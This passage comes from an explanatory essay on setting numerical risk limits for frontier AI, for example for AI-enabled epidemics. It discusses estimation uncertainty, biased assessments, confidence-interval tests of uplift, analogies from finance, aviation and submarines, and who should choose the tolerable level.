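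A numerical limit also makes the company commit to a tolerable level of risk before it knows how risky its new model is. Once the model is finished, the company has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. xAI's record suggests this concern is justified, although its thresholds concerned capabilities rather than risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left them out. The thresholds did not prevent the release, but they let outsiders notice that the standard had changed.

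A risk limit also helps a regulator in a fast-moving field because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. A rule requiring a certain kind of classifier might be obsolete in two years, whereas a limit on deaths would let companies look for cheaper or better methods. But the regulator would have to check each company's risk estimate, and might have to produce its own.

### Three objections

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues also point out that the necessary information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might want to attack. In Righetti's estimate, for example, a developer could help measure how much AI improves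 laboratory skill, but only a government could do much to narrow the hundredfold uncertainty about intent.

Research since 2024 has produced more estimates, but the biological ones are not much more trustworthy. Righetti put numbers on every step of an attack, and Clymer and colleagues showed how a company might use tests of its safeguards to estimate a yearly risk. Anterola and colleagues calculated an allowance for cybercrime but decided the evidence on biological weapons could not support one. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable AI systems, and noted that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

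Companies can also bias their risk estimates downward. Suppose one assessor estimates the probability of each of five stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and makes each a third lower than the evidence suggests. Each change looks minor, but when the probabilities are multiplied, the final estimate is 7.6 times too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor. If only one of the five understates the probability, the final estimate is too low by a factor of just 1.5, and no assessor can easily tell what answer would bring it under the limit. This works less well if the company picks all five assessors, so Koessler and colleagues also recommend using outside assessors.

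The last objection is that choosing a limit requires value judgements people will disagree about: how much a life is worth, how much future generations count, and whether it is worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one. However, companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, usually without stating them, so refusing to choose a number doesn't avoid them.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company would use them to help set its capability thresholds, along with expert judgement and safe design principles such as several independent safeguards. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to pay for more tests by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

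They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. This exception is risky because a company will be most inclined to distrust an estimate when acting on it would be expensive. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the company to publish its reasons.

### Does a poor estimate help or mislead?

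The answer depends on how far the model's risk is from the limit. Suppose a regulator applies HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year, which HSE chose for industrial accidents, to epidemics that could kill millions. The table shows the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic for three leak rates, using the low, central and high values of Righetti's estimate for a future AI system.

| Leak rate | If the system adds 0.1 points without safeguards | If it adds 0.9 points | If it adds 10 points |
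|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no working safeguards) | 1 in 1,000, fails | 1 in 110, fails | 1 in 10, fails |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000, passes | 1 in 5,600, passes | 1 in 500, fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million, passes | 1 in 110,000, passes | 1 in 10,000, passes |

An unprotected system fails at every value in the range, so a regulator could reject it with some confidence despite a hundredfold uncertainty about the risk. The same would apply to an open-weight model if attackers could remove its safeguards and it had the abilities Righetti describes. At a leak rate of one in 50, whether the system passes depends on which estimate the regulator believes, so the central estimate of one in 5,600 is too uncertain to prove that the system is safe.

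The doubtful zone covers leak rates between one in 500 and one in five. A regulator could publish those boundaries in advance, refuse to allow models with leak rates above one in five, and require outside review or better evidence for models within the zone. It could then use the leak rate to decide the clear cases and focus its attention on the rest.

A much stricter limit would be less useful because it could not distinguish a good safeguard from an excellent one. If the regulator extended HSE's point to millions of deaths at a slope of -1, the limit would be hardest to meet at about 3.2 million deaths, where it would allow one event in 325 million years. About a fifth of the epidemics on the curve fitted to Righetti's range are at least that deadly, so the doubtful zone would run from a leak rate of one in 65,000 to one in 6.5 million. No company could demonstrate such rates by testing,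 so a claim to have met the limit would rest on a calculation that nobody could check. The limit could still express how serious an epidemic would be.

The regulator also has to decide who bears the risk when measurements are uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests two possible tests of the extra ability that a model gives its users. One requires the average measured value to be below the threshold, and the other requires the top of its confidence interval to be below it.

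Suppose the threshold is an uplift of ten percentage points. In a trial with 50 novices in each group, three succeed at a laboratory task with the model's help and one succeeds without it. The measured uplift is four points, with a 95% confidence interval from about -4 to 12. The model passes if the threshold applies to the measured uplift but fails if it applies to the top of the interval. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 6.4, and the model would pass either way. Applying the threshold to the top of the interval therefore gives a company a reason to run a larger trial, while applying it to the measured uplift lets the company pass with a trial too small to rule out uplift above the threshold.

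A number can also mislead through what it leaves out. Banks often measure risk using value at risk. A portfolio with a one-day value at risk of $1 million at the 95% level should lose no more than $1 million on 95% of days. A portfolio that loses $100 million on 4% of days and never more than $1 million on the others would meet a limit of $1 million, but its average loss on the worst 5% of days would be about $80 million. Bank regulators therefore also require stress tests, which examine how a bank would cope with a severe recession or a market crash, whatever its probability.

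Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found a similar mixture in all five fields they reviewed: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. An airliner, for instance, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even though this rarely happens. An AI regulator could likewise require a model to remain safe when any one of its safeguards fails. Testers could switch off a classifier and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, without estimating how often classifiers fail.

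The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the strongest precedent for distrusting estimated probabilities. It accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, to certify that a submarine can stay watertight and recover from flooding. Estimated probabilities don't count because nobody can verify them. But engineers use such estimates for new technologies with no safety record. For example, an analysis of fire risks from lithium-ion batteries on submarines used them to guide design changes. This use of estimates is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

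Even a doubtful estimate can reveal weaknesses. Touzet and colleagues note that the accident at Three Mile Island combined several equipment failures and human errors, a sequence of the kind that traditional nuclear safety analysis had struggled to predict. The probabilistic methods of the 1970s were much better suited to finding such sequences. An AI company's estimate of total deaths might be badly wrong and still show that accounts that bypass its filters deserve more attention than adding another jailbreak filter.

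Capability thresholds also have the problem of false authority. Someone who sets the limit at "meaningful uplift" is guessing how much harm will follow. Because the guess is hidden, it is harder to criticize than a published probability with a wide range.

### Who should choose the level?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set AI risk limits, because the public would bear most of the harm from a company's mistake. Raman and colleagues agree that companies should not set limits alone. They cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately if a model crossed such a threshold. Neither result shows what level of risk the experts would choose as the limit.

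Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a limit fixed in advance before certifying the model for release. The people who decide how much risk is tolerable would then not be the ones who profit from the release. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognize a bad estimate, and access to intelligence that the developer lacks.

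None of these proposals gives the number. Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers. Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, and suggest that developers of open-weight models might stop halfway to the ability of a human expert. Their threshold for biological weapons also limits capability, requiring that a model not be "substantially more useful" than existing sources. When they illustrate how a threshold for a different risk might include likelihood, they write "x%" and "y%" instead of figures.

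Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of some AI disasters must be zero, and Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. To meet a limit of zero, a developer would have to prove that the disaster was impossible, which is also the difficulty with Hong Kong's cut-off for accidents above 1,000 deaths. Touzet and colleagues admit that present AI systems do not allow such proofs, because developers train them on data instead of designing each part, and they call for research into systems that would. Even those systems might not rule out misuse, because an attacker's request can be identical to a student's.

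Koessler and colleagues offer a more practical way to keep a limit firm while still accounting for benefits. A regulator should weigh AI's benefits when it sets the limit, but a company that exceeds the limit should not be able to cite those benefits again as an excuse.

Most regulators have copied their limits from elsewhere, but Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a direct comparison of costs and benefits, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. The choice may also differ between countries. Raman and colleagues observe that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one.

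Public consultation, which the NRC used for its safety goals, would make the choice more legitimate, but the answers would depend on how the regulator described the risk. HSE's point would allow AI to cause one epidemic every 5,000 years on average, which is equivalent to a 2% chance of one in the next century. People might approve that limit if they saw only the first description, but reject it if they saw only the second.
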